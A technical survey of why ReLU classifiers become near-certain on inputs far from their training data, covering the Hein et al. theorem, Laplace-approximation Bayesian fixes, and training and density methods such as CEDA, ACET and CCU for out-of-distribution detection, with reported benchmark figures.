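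Croce and colleagues trained robust models by starting from an ImageNet classifier that was already robust. With two attack steps per training image and 50 passes through the data, a model that started from an ordinary classifier kept 2.6% accuracy under perturbations of up to 4/255, while one that started from a robust classifier kept 86.7%. Their ensemble of attacks includes no black-box attack, and they warn that it could overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks its gradients.

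Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and many use CLIP to process them, so an attacker who can alter a picture can interfere with the answer. According to the Hein group's news page at the University of Tübingen, the group fine-tuned CLIP on adversarial examples without using labels. Replacing the original CLIP with this version makes models such as LLaVA 1.5 more robust too. In 2025 the group reported that robust CLIP models are also better than ordinary ones at measuring how similar images are, and that their robustness is useful for filtering out sexual content, because people have a motive to evade the filter.

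## Why ReLU networks become certain far from their training data

Adversarial examples lie close to real test images. In 2018 Hein and colleagues studied inputs far from the training data instead, and proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, are almost always certain about them. The proof depends only on the kind of function these networks compute, so more training data or longer training would not change the result.

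### A function made of flat pieces

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function $\max(0, t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one hidden layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$, adds a vector $b_1$, applies ReLU to every entry, then multiplies by $W_2$ and adds $b_2$ to get the logits.

For any given input, each hidden unit is either on, meaning it passes its number on, or off, meaning it outputs zero. Let $\Sigma$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The logits are then

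$$z = W_2\,\Sigma\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = Vx + a, \qquad V = W_2 \Sigma W_1,\quad a = W_2 \Sigma b_1 + b_2$$

As long as no unit switches on or off, $V$ and $a$ stay the same and the network is affine, so the logits change at a constant rate in any given direction. Deeper networks work the same way, with one matrix $\Sigma$ for each hidden layer.

The input space therefore divides into regions, each with its own on-off pattern. Within a pattern, every hidden unit confines the input to one side of a plane. A region is the overlap of these half-spaces, so it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. The same description covers convolutions, skip connections, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them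 to zero.

### Following a ray outwards

Multiplying any input $x$ by a growing number $t$ moves the point $tx$ outward along a ray from the origin. Hein and colleagues first show that this ray eventually enters a region and never leaves it.

Each region is convex, so if two points on the ray lie in the same region, the part of the ray between them does too. The ray therefore cannot return to a region it has left. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay in it for good.

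In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $t\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$ and the angle brackets denote the dot product. Each logit is now a straight line in $t$. Let $k$ be the class with the steepest line. Its softmax probability is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{-t\,\langle v_k - v_l,\,x\rangle + a_l - a_k}}$$

Class $k$ has the largest slope, so every $\langle v_k - v_l, x\rangle$ is positive. Every term in the sum therefore shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, and the probability tends to 1.

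A network with one input, $x$, shows how quickly confidence can grow. It has two hidden units, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and the logit of each of its two classes is half of one unit's output. For positive $x$, the logits are $0.5x$ and 0, so the gap between them grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. If all the training data lie between −2 and 2, the confidence is at most 73% within that range, but it reaches 99.3% at $x = 10$ and 99.995% at $x = 20$.

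### The exceptions

The theorem holds for almost any direction $x$. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope, so that $\langle v_k - v_l, x\rangle = 0$. If the rows $v_k$ and $v_l$ differ, this equation describes a plane through the origin. There are finitely many such planes because there are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so a randomly chosen direction lies on one of them with probability zero.

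If two rows of $V$ are identical, however, the two classes tie in every direction within that region. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that no region has two identical rows. They consider this a very weak condition, since it is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. If a region did violate it, the theorem would not apply to rays that end in that region, but it would still apply to all others. They also say that nobody knows how to make a network violate the condition on purpose in all of its outer regions.

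A constant output is easy to construct in a tiny network. Without its second hidden unit, the example network gives logits of 0 and 0 for every negative $x$, so its confidence stays at 50%. In a wide network, all the relevant units would have to be off at once for the output to be constant.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the theorem to inputs with a single extreme feature. For instance, one extreme laboratory value in a hospital record could make a network certain, provided that this feature affects every class's logit differently. The extension needs a stricter condition, that $V$ contains no zeros. They checked this condition for a small classifier with two-dimensional inputs, and it failed at about 6.3% of the points they plotted, all in one outer region.

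Ulmer and Cinà also studied ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks and are a common way of estimating uncertainty. Far from the training data, four popular uncertainty measures settle at fixed values, but for an ensemble the fixed value need not be complete certainty. If three of five networks become certain of one class and two of another, the average confidence in the first class is 60%. Whether an ensemble signals uncertainty therefore depends on whether its networks happen to disagree, and Ulmer and Cinà conclude that ensembles do not detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) reports a similar result from tests of six methods on three synthetic two-class datasets. None of the four methods based on neural networks, two of them ensembles, gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of data away from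 the training examples.

### Why temperature and rejection don't help

Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature $T$ also divides every slope by $T$, but the gap between the logits still grows without limit. With a temperature of 10, the example network reaches 99.3% confidence at a distance of 100 instead of 10. Keeping confidence from approaching 100% would require a temperature that rises with distance, and one can't tell from the logits alone how far away an input is.

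A reject option, which declines to classify an input when confidence is below a threshold, fails more clearly. With a threshold of 90%, the example network would reject all of its training data and accept everything beyond a distance of about 4.4. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method that uses only the classifier's output can identify inputs far from the training data, and that fixing the problem requires changing the network itself.

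### Radial basis function networks

Not every classifier behaves this way. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the $N$ training points $x_l$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert_2^2}$$

Each training point contributes a bump that fades with distance, and $\gamma$ controls how fast. Far from all the training points, every logit is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. This effect was already known, but Hein and colleagues found no published proof, so they wrote one that gives an explicit distance beyond which it holds.

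Let $\alpha$ be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes, and let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training point. No two logits can then differ by more than $\alpha e^{-\gamma r^2}$. It follows that every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, as soon as

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$$

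With $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 10$, ten classes and a tolerance of 0.01, the right-hand side is $\log(10/0.0953) \approx 4.65$, so a distance of about 2.2 is enough. Beyond that distance, every class has a probability between 9% and 11%. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the bumps are ten times as wide and the required distance is about 22.

Hein and colleagues used the bound for RBF networks to show that their minimal requirement can be met. They did not propose replacing ReLU networks with RBF networks, and they called a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

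### Valid images lie in a box

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a ray soon leaves the set of valid images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. To measure how far out a network becomes certain, they multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until an ordinarily trained network was 99.9% confident. They also clipped scaled images back to the valid range and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence.

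| Training data | Median factor over 10,000 trials | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Except on MNIST, the factors are far too large to produce valid images. (The training methods that Hein and colleagues propose in the same paper raise the factor on three of the four datasets but can't remove the effect.) The clipped images are valid, but clipping moves them off the ray, so the theorem doesn't explain the last column. The networks' confidence on these images is an empirical finding. Scaling a noise image by 8.1 and clipping it would set about 88% of its values to full brightness.

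Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu develop this point in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. In the theorem, "far" inputs are scaled-up images, while most people who worry about unfamiliar images mean pictures of other things at normal brightness. Softmax confidence detects those pictures far better than chance, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only one to five points of AUROC. Pearce and his co-authors argue that two-dimensional plots of confidence growing away from the data mislead readers about deep networks. The later layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes, and a picture of something else tends to produce weaker responses or unusual combinations of them. Detection failures in their tests came less from extrapolation than from outliers whose last-layer features resembled those of training images.

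Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* across eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. They compared each network's predictions with the best constant prediction, which ignores the input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, or 10% per class on CIFAR-10. The less the test data resembled the training data, the closer the predictions came to this constant. The activations of unfamiliar inputs overlapped less with the directions that the weight matrices amplify, so they shrank from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominated the output.

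This is compatible with the theorem. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying the image by 100 multiplies the logits by 100. An unfamiliar picture might produce a gap of 0.1 between the logits of two classes, which gives a confidence of 52%. Multiplying that picture by 100 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%.

Networks tend to become more cautious, but not always. Kang and colleagues report that the trend reversed for adversarial examples on MNIST, which produced larger activations than ordinary digits did. It also reversed for a network that estimates age from faces when they added isolated bright and dark pixels to the images, perhaps because the network processed the rough texture as wrinkles.

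### Other activation functions

Many newer networks use GELU, a smooth function close to ReLU, so they have no exactly flat regions. Ulmer and Cinà left this case open. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn that the theorem does not automatically apply to GELU networks. The GELU network they measured diverged on both sides, unlike a single GELU unit, which levels off on one side and keeps growing on the other.

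The theorem's conclusion also holds for GELU networks built from the layers covered above. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.17. If one replaces every ReLU with GELU and keeps the weights, each layer adds a limited error and multiplies the error it receives by at most a fixed factor. The final logits therefore differ from those of the ReLU network by at most a constant, however distant the input. Wherever the ReLU network becomes certain under the theorem, the gap between its largest logit and the others grows without limit. A bounded difference can't offset that growth, so the GELU network becomes certain too.

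With a bounded activation function such as tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1, the logits are bounded too, so confidence can't tend to 1. It can still be too high, because with two classes a gap of only 5 between the logits gives 99.3% confidence.

### Normalisation layers and transformers

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that confidence can tend to 1 only if the gap between the logits grows without limit. Any step that keeps the logits bounded therefore prevents this. Layer normalisation keeps them bounded by rescaling each input's activations separately to a standard size, so an activation vector a hundred times larger gives practically the same output. The theorem still holds with batch normalisation, because after training it applies a fixed shift and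 scale calculated from the training data, which is another affine step.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks that predict a number rather than a class. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. With one layer-normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the expected output after training stays bounded for every input. This guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights. They also prove that, even with layer normalisation, no single bound holds for every set of weights that fits the training data equally well.

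Transformers usually normalise the activations once more just before the output layer. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that this final step alone keeps the output bounded for any input. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes how, in language models, the normalised activations lie on a sphere, which the output layer turns into an ellipse on which all the logits must lie.

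The ReLU theorem therefore doesn't apply to such transformers, but a bound on the logits can be too loose to prevent near-certain predictions. Normalising 768 activations to a root mean square of 1 gives a vector of length 27.7. If the output weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can be 27.7 apart, which gives the less likely class a probability of about one in a trillion.

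### Building in uncertainty

At the 2019 conference where the theorem appeared, Hein told CVPR Daily that the next step was to modify networks so that they provably give all classes equal confidence far from the data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) presents one such architecture. Bayesian methods can at least keep the confidence from approaching 1 far from the data.

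Adding an extra class for "none of these" and training it on outliers doesn't guarantee that this class will win far from the data, because the theorem also applies to the enlarged set of classes, and an ordinary class may still have the steepest slope. PreLoad, a method by Rashid and colleagues, makes the extra class's logit grow faster by computing it as a weighted sum of the squares of the last layer's features, with positive weights. Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.5 for an ordinary class, and its square has a weight of 0.1 for the extra class. When the feature's value is 2, the ordinary class leads with a logit of 1 against 0.4, but when the value is 20, the extra class leads with 40 against 10.

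The researchers tested outlier detectors for CIFAR-10 on noise scaled up by a factor of 10,000 and on six ordinary outlier sets, four of images and two of noise. The figures are false positive rates at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five runs.

| Detector | Scaled noise | Ordinary outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary network | 100.0% | 51.1% |
| Confidence after training for equal probabilities on outliers | 100.0% | 11.7% |
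| Extra class, ordinary logit | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Density model of the last layer's features | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| PreLoad | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The 20.0% average has an error bar of 20 points, which fits a detector that failed completely in one run of five and worked perfectly in the other four. On SVHN the average was 80% with the same error bar, which fits complete failure in four runs of five. Chance apparently determined whether the network chose the extra class for inputs far from the data.

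Performance on scaled noise is a poor guide to performance on ordinary outliers. The density model makes no errors on the noise but accepts 38% of the ordinary outliers, while the model with an extra class and no guarantee does as well on them as PreLoad. A guarantee at infinity protects against broken sensors and wrongly scaled inputs, but recognising an unfamiliar photograph depends mostly on the outliers used in training.

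## Bayesian corrections to far-away confidence

Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, although many nearby values would fit the training images almost as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that a Gaussian distribution over the weights stops a two-class ReLU network from becoming certain far from its training data. Using a distribution for only the last layer's weights is enough.

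### The Laplace approximation

They get the Gaussian from the Laplace approximation, which works on a network that is already trained. The mean is the trained weights. The covariance comes from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at those weights:

$$\Sigma = \left(H + \tfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I\right)^{-1}$$

If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight closely and its variance is small. The prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ describes how large the weights could plausibly be before the data are seen. For a single weight with a loss curvature of 4 and a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2.

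Inverting this matrix is infeasible for millions of weights, so Kristiadi and his co-authors mostly apply the method to the last layer alone. For a two-class version of the large network ResNet-152, that means inverting a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix once. They also tested two cruder approximations that cover all layers. The diagonal approximation leaves out all correlations between weights, while the Kronecker-factored approximation keeps some of the correlations within each layer.

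### Dividing the logit by its uncertainty

With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features that the fixed layers compute, and $\mu$ the trained last-layer weights. Under the Gaussian, the gap has mean $m = \mu^\top \varphi(x)$ and variance $v = \varphi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \varphi(x)$. A standard approximation to the averaged prediction is

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}, \qquad a = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,v}}$$

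The division leaves the network's answers, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged.

Now multiply the input by a growing number $t$. The ray eventually stays in one linear region, where the features have the form $tu + c$ for fixed vectors $u$ and $c$. The mean gap therefore grows in proportion to $t$. The variance contains the features twice, so it grows with $t^2$, and its square root grows with $t$ as well. The two factors cancel, leaving

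$$a \;\to\; \frac{\mu^\top u}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,u^\top \Sigma\, u}}$$

This number is finite, so the confidence stays below 100%. If all the weights are uncertain, the gradient of the gap with respect to the weights replaces the features, and this gradient also grows in proportion to $t$.

The earlier one-input network, whose logit gap is $0.5x$ for positive $x$, shows how much depends on the size of the variance. Suppose the weight 0.5 has one of these standard deviations:

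| Standard deviation of the weight | Confidence at x = 2 (edge of the training data) | At x = 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | 73.1% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 73.0% | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| 0.5 | 70.0% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| 2 | 59.2% | 59.8% | 59.8% |

Far from the data, nearly every set of weights gives one class or the other a confidence close to 100%. The averaged confidence is then roughly the share of weight settings that predict the leading class, and this share doesn't depend on distance. A weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 is positive in 84% of draws, close to the 83% in the table. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight is almost never negative, so the limit is only negligibly below 100%. The theorem rules out complete certainty, but it doesn't guarantee that the confidence falls near 50%.

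A larger prior variance lowers the limit, but it also lowers the confidence on familiar images, as in the last row. Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the prior variance to balance good predictions on real validation images against low confidence on random noise. The proof works for any Gaussian, whether or not it comes from Bayes' rule. When they gave every last-layer weight the same variance, the confidence far from the training data was still bounded, but the predictions near it lost their structure.

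### Results on scaled noise and on real pictures

For the two-class tests, Kristiadi and colleagues used the two classes in each dataset that are hardest to tell apart. On noise images scaled up by a factor of 100, the network trained on the CIFAR-10 pair had an average confidence of 98.9%. The last-layer approximation lowered this to 50.6%, but it also lowered average confidence on the real test images from 96.3% to 76.4%.

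The theorem doesn't cover more than two classes, so there the evidence is experimental. These are average confidences on noise scaled up by 2,000, in per cent:

| Training data | Ordinary network | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 10 |
| SVHN | 98.7 | 27.5 | 60.8 | 62.4 | 10 |
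| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 41.5 | 37.1 | 1 |

The last-layer version did best on three datasets but failed on MNIST. Kristiadi and his co-authors suspect that the variances for MNIST were too small, as in the 0.1 row of the example.

The gains on ordinary outliers were modest. Across eight pairs of datasets, the last-layer version raised AUROC by 0.6 to 2.8 points, for instance from 95.8% to 96.4% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But it required very little extra computation. Fitting it to the CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds, and predictions for the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. The all-layer versions took 100 and 151 seconds for the same predictions because they run the whole network again for each random draw of weights.

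The method gives little protection against a search for the worst input. The team used PGD to find valid images, close to random noise, that the ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified with 100% confidence. The last-layer version was still 99.7% confident on these images, and the Kronecker-factored version was 99.2% confident. The attack targeted the ordinary network, so attacking the Bayesian versions directly might raise their confidence further.

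The method can also supplement training on outlier images. A CIFAR-10 network trained that way was 99.1% confident on the scaled noise, and the last-layer approximation lowered this to 25.0%. AUROC against SVHN hardly changed, going from 98.8% to 98.7%.

### Infinitely many features

In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020, published at NeurIPS 2021), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig attribute the remaining confidence to the finite number of ReLU features. Once an input is far enough from the training data, no more features switch on, so the variance can grow only with the square of the distance.

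Their remedy is to add features that keep switching on. For one input $x$, they place a feature $\max(0, x-c)$ at every position $c > 0$ and give each a random weight with mean zero. At a distance $x$, the features with $c < x$ are on, and each contributes variance in proportion to $(x-c)^2$. Together they contribute

$$\sigma^2 \int_0^x (x-c)^2\, dc = \frac{\sigma^2 x^3}{3}$$

They add mirror-image features for negative inputs and average over all pixel values for a whole image. The standard deviation now grows with $t^{1.5}$ while the mean gap still grows with $t$, so $a$ shrinks towards zero. They prove that every class then gets the same probability in the limit, for any number of classes.

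The position of the features matters as much as their number. In a standard Bayesian model with infinitely many ReLU features that all bend at the origin, the variance grows only quadratically, because no further features switch on along a ray from the origin.

The new features don't need training. Their average contribution is zero, so the mean logits don't change, and their variance is negligible near the origin, where the data lie after centring and scaling. The software adds random noise of the right variance to the logits. This takes one extra pass through the network per image, in addition to the many that a Bayesian prediction usually needs.

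The decline can be slow. In the one-input example with a standard deviation of 0.5, adding these features with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ gives a confidence of 80% at a distance of 20, 70% at 200 and 58% at 2,000. How quickly the confidence drops depends on $\sigma^2$, which the user has to choose.

On noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000, the extension lowered the confidence of an all-layer Kronecker approximation from 64.5% to 29.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 27.5% on SVHN. Under the theorem, confidence should fall to 10%. It probably stayed higher because each prediction is an average over only ten random draws. When the variance is huge, each draw puts nearly all its probability on a random class. If all ten classes were equally likely, the most frequent one would still appear 2.75 times in ten draws on average, giving a confidence of 27.5%.

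### Why the gain shrinks near the training classes

Valid images can't be scaled up by 2,000, so Kristiadi and colleagues also applied the construction to hidden-layer activations. An unfamiliar picture can lie far from the training data in those activations even if its pixel values are ordinary. They tuned one scale per layer on real validation images, with or without artificial noise images. The table gives some of the false positive rates at the threshold that accepts 95% of genuine images.

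| Training data and outliers | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | Extension, tuned on real images | Extension, tuned with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, uniform noise | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, handwritten letters | 24.5% | 23.3% | 21.9% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10, grey pictures of clothes | 45.3% | 34.7% | 34.5% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 61.5% | 58.2% | 58.2% | 54.7% |
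| CIFAR-100, uniform noise | 55.8% | 47.0% | 24.0% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 77.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% |

The extension helps a great deal with noise and with pictures that look nothing like the training set. It helps a little or not at all with photographs of subjects like those in the training set, and can do slight harm there when the training data is CIFAR-100. This difference is lost in the averages. On MNIST, the average false positive rate fell from 24.8% to 3.9%, mostly because of the noise images.

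Tuning with noise also made the confidence on real images less accurate. The calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 2.8% with last-layer Laplace, 3.6% with the extension tuned on real images, and 12.5% with the extension tuned with noise. Kristiadi and his co-authors explain that a single scale per layer can't give outliers a high variance and nearby training images a low one.

### Does exact Bayesian inference detect outliers?

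D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that replacing the Gaussian approximation with exact inference might not improve the weak results. Suppose a model can represent only two functions, which differ everywhere. A few data points are enough to determine which one is right, and the uncertainty then vanishes everywhere, even where there are no data. Bayesian uncertainty flags unfamiliar inputs only if the functions that fit the training data differ on those inputs, and that depends on the prior.

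A neural network's architecture and the distribution of its weights determine its prior over functions. D'Angelo and Henning tested infinitely wide networks, which allow exact inference in regression, on data from a mixture of two Gaussians. With common architectures, the uncertainty didn't reflect where the data lay. Finite networks behaved similarly under a sampling method that is much more accurate than the Laplace approximation. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel did give high uncertainty away from the data because, as in RBF networks, each training point has only a local effect.

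They also see a conflict with generalisation. A prior that lets a network generalise well makes the plausible functions agree beyond the training data, which lowers the uncertainty on outliers. None of this contradicts the theorems of Kristiadi and colleagues, which concern behaviour as the distance goes to infinity. But it undermines the idea that a better approximation to the Bayesian answer will automatically be a better outlier detector.

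### Laplace methods in 2025 and 2026

In *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig start from the premise that Laplace uncertainty is not necessarily calibrated. They add hidden units that leave the predictions unchanged but change the Hessian, and train those units to improve the uncertainty.

The choice of approximation still matters. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) reports that low-rank versions of the covariance outperformed the other Laplace variants tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. *laplax* (2025), a paper on a Laplace software package, credits the 2020 result with fixing overconfidence in classifiers and describes Laplace methods as comparable to other approaches on a recent uncertainty benchmark.

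Researchers disagree about how much uncertainty the last-layer method misses. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the method ignores uncertainty about the features themselves and assumes a posterior with a single peak. *CLAPS* (2025) demonstrates the first problem in regression with synthetic data. The last-layer uncertainty responded to unfamiliar inputs whose features were also unusual. But when inputs had changed substantially and the network still mapped them to ordinary-looking features, the prediction error rose while the uncertainty stayed modest.

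Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of last-layer methods in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*. They approximated networks as linear functions of either all their weights or only the last layer's, and compared the uncertainties on regression, classification and language tasks. The last-layer version matched the full one on all three kinds of task with much less computation, and often rivalled ensembles of separately trained networks. They conclude that the uncertainty lies in how a network uses its features rather than in the features themselves.

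The comparison shows that extending this kind of approximation to all the weights gains little. It doesn't show that either version can detect an unfamiliar photograph whose features resemble those of the training data. Both start from the same trained network, and if that network didn't learn to distinguish such a photograph from its own classes, adding a distribution around its weights may not help.

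## Training networks to be unsure away from their data

The Laplace approximation leaves a trained network's weights unchanged and gives little protection against a search for the worst input. Hein's group also worked on a more direct remedy. They showed the network unfamiliar images during training and penalised it for being confident about them. Between 2018 and 2021 the group published five such methods, and each one after the first fixed a weakness in an earlier one.

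### Noise images and the worst point near them

The first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of every training batch with noise images $z$ and adds a second term to the loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_k \log p_k(z)\right]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the training images. The second is the logarithm of the confidence on noise, which is lowest when all classes get the same probability. Hein and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half from random values. They then blurred all the noise images and rescaled them to the full brightness range.

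CEDA lowers confidence at the noise images themselves, but not necessarily right beside them. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore penalises the worst point in a neighbourhood of each noise image:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\right]$$

PGD searches for this point in 40 steps of size 0.0075. The radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It can be this large because an image within that distance of noise still looks like noise, so training doesn't penalise the network for recognising a real cat.

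The same search serves as a test. An attack on an OOD detector starts from an image that belongs to no class and looks nearby for the point that the detector finds most familiar. If the detector uses confidence, this is the point with the highest confidence in any class. Hein and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD at test time. Their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Images | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, CEDA | Confidence, ACET | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, CEDA | AUROC, ACET |
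|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 | – | – | – |
| SVHN | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Noise, attacked | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| Adversarial examples | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 51.2 |

CEDA gives low confidence on random noise, but an attack can alter the noise slightly so that confidence becomes high. This also happened on SVHN, where CEDA gave attacked noise 94.6% confidence and ACET gave it 10.1%, and on CIFAR-100, where the figures were 98.5% and 1.3%. On MNIST, CEDA alone was enough to keep confidence low on attacked noise. Neither method changed the test error by more than 0.8 points on any of the four datasets. ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples made from test images, although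 its training included none.

Training on noise made house numbers (the SVHN row) much easier to detect but hardly changed the results for photographs more like those in CIFAR-10 (the CIFAR-100 row). Networks trained with ACET still became overconfident, but farther from the data. On CIFAR-10, the median factor by which noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

At about the same time, another group proposed Outlier Exposure, which trains networks to have low confidence on a large collection of real photographs instead of on noise. Hein's group adopted this approach in its later methods and later versions of CEDA and ACET, using the 80 Million Tiny Images collection.

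### Density models with a guarantee

ACET comes with no proof. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the model itself. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), estimates two densities, $q_{\text{in}}$ for images like the training data and $q_{\text{out}}$ for all others, and uses them to weigh the network's answer against a uniform one. With $K$ classes and equal weight on both kinds of image, the prediction is

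$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)\,q_{\text{in}}(x)+\frac{1}{K}\,q_{\text{out}}(x)}{q_{\text{in}}(x)+q_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The ranking of the classes is still the network's own, so the densities affect only the confidence. Let $r = q_{\text{in}}(x)/q_{\text{out}}(x)$. Since $p_{\text{net}}$ is at most 1,

$$p(y\mid x)\;\le\;\frac{r+\frac{1}{K}}{r+1}\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}\bigl(1+(K-1)\,r\bigr)$$

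It remains to show that $r$ goes to zero far from the data. Each density is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps. Take one bump of each kind, with centres $\mu$ and $\nu$, widths $\sigma$ and $\theta$, and heights $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$r=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\exp\left(-\frac{d(x,\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{d(x,\nu)^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

The triangle inequality gives $d(x,\nu) \le D + d(\mu,\nu)$, where $D = d(x,\mu)$. The exponent is then at most $-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{\theta^2}\right)D^2$ plus terms that grow no faster than $D$. If $\theta$ is larger than $\sigma$, the squared term is negative and dominates as $D$ grows, so $r$ goes to zero and the probability of every class approaches $1/K$. The same argument works for full mixtures if we bound the numerator by its largest exponential times the sum of the heights and keep a single bump in the denominator.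 During training, Meinke and Hein keep every outlier bump at least twice as wide as the widest bump for familiar images.

In a one-dimensional example with ten classes, both bumps are centred at zero, with widths 1 and 2, so $\alpha/\beta$ is 2. The upper bound on the confidence falls quickly, from 70% at the centre to 15.8% at a distance of 3 and 10.02% at a distance of 5.

The model also gives a bound for a whole ball of radius $R$. If a centre is at distance $d$ from the ball's centre, every point in the ball is at least $d - R$ and at most $d + R$ from it. Using the minimum distance for familiar-image centres and the maximum for outlier centres gives an upper limit on $r$. In the example, a ball of radius 1 around the point 5 gets a bound of 15.1%. The true maximum is lower, at 10.4%, because no point can be at distance 4 and distance 6 from the same centre at once.

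### Which detectors collapse

Meinke and Hein drew 200 images of uniform noise and computed, for each image, the largest region in which their model's confidence is guaranteed to be at most 11% (1.1% on CIFAR-100). They attacked ten detectors inside these regions, using PGD with 500 steps and 50 restarts. The table gives AUROC in per cent for nine of the ten detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

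| Detector | Uniform noise | Noise after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary network | 96.8 | 0.0 |
| Average of five networks | 96.6 | 0.0 |
| ODIN (rescaled logits and a slightly shifted image) | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Mahalanobis (distance to the class means of the features) | 100.0 | 0.0 |
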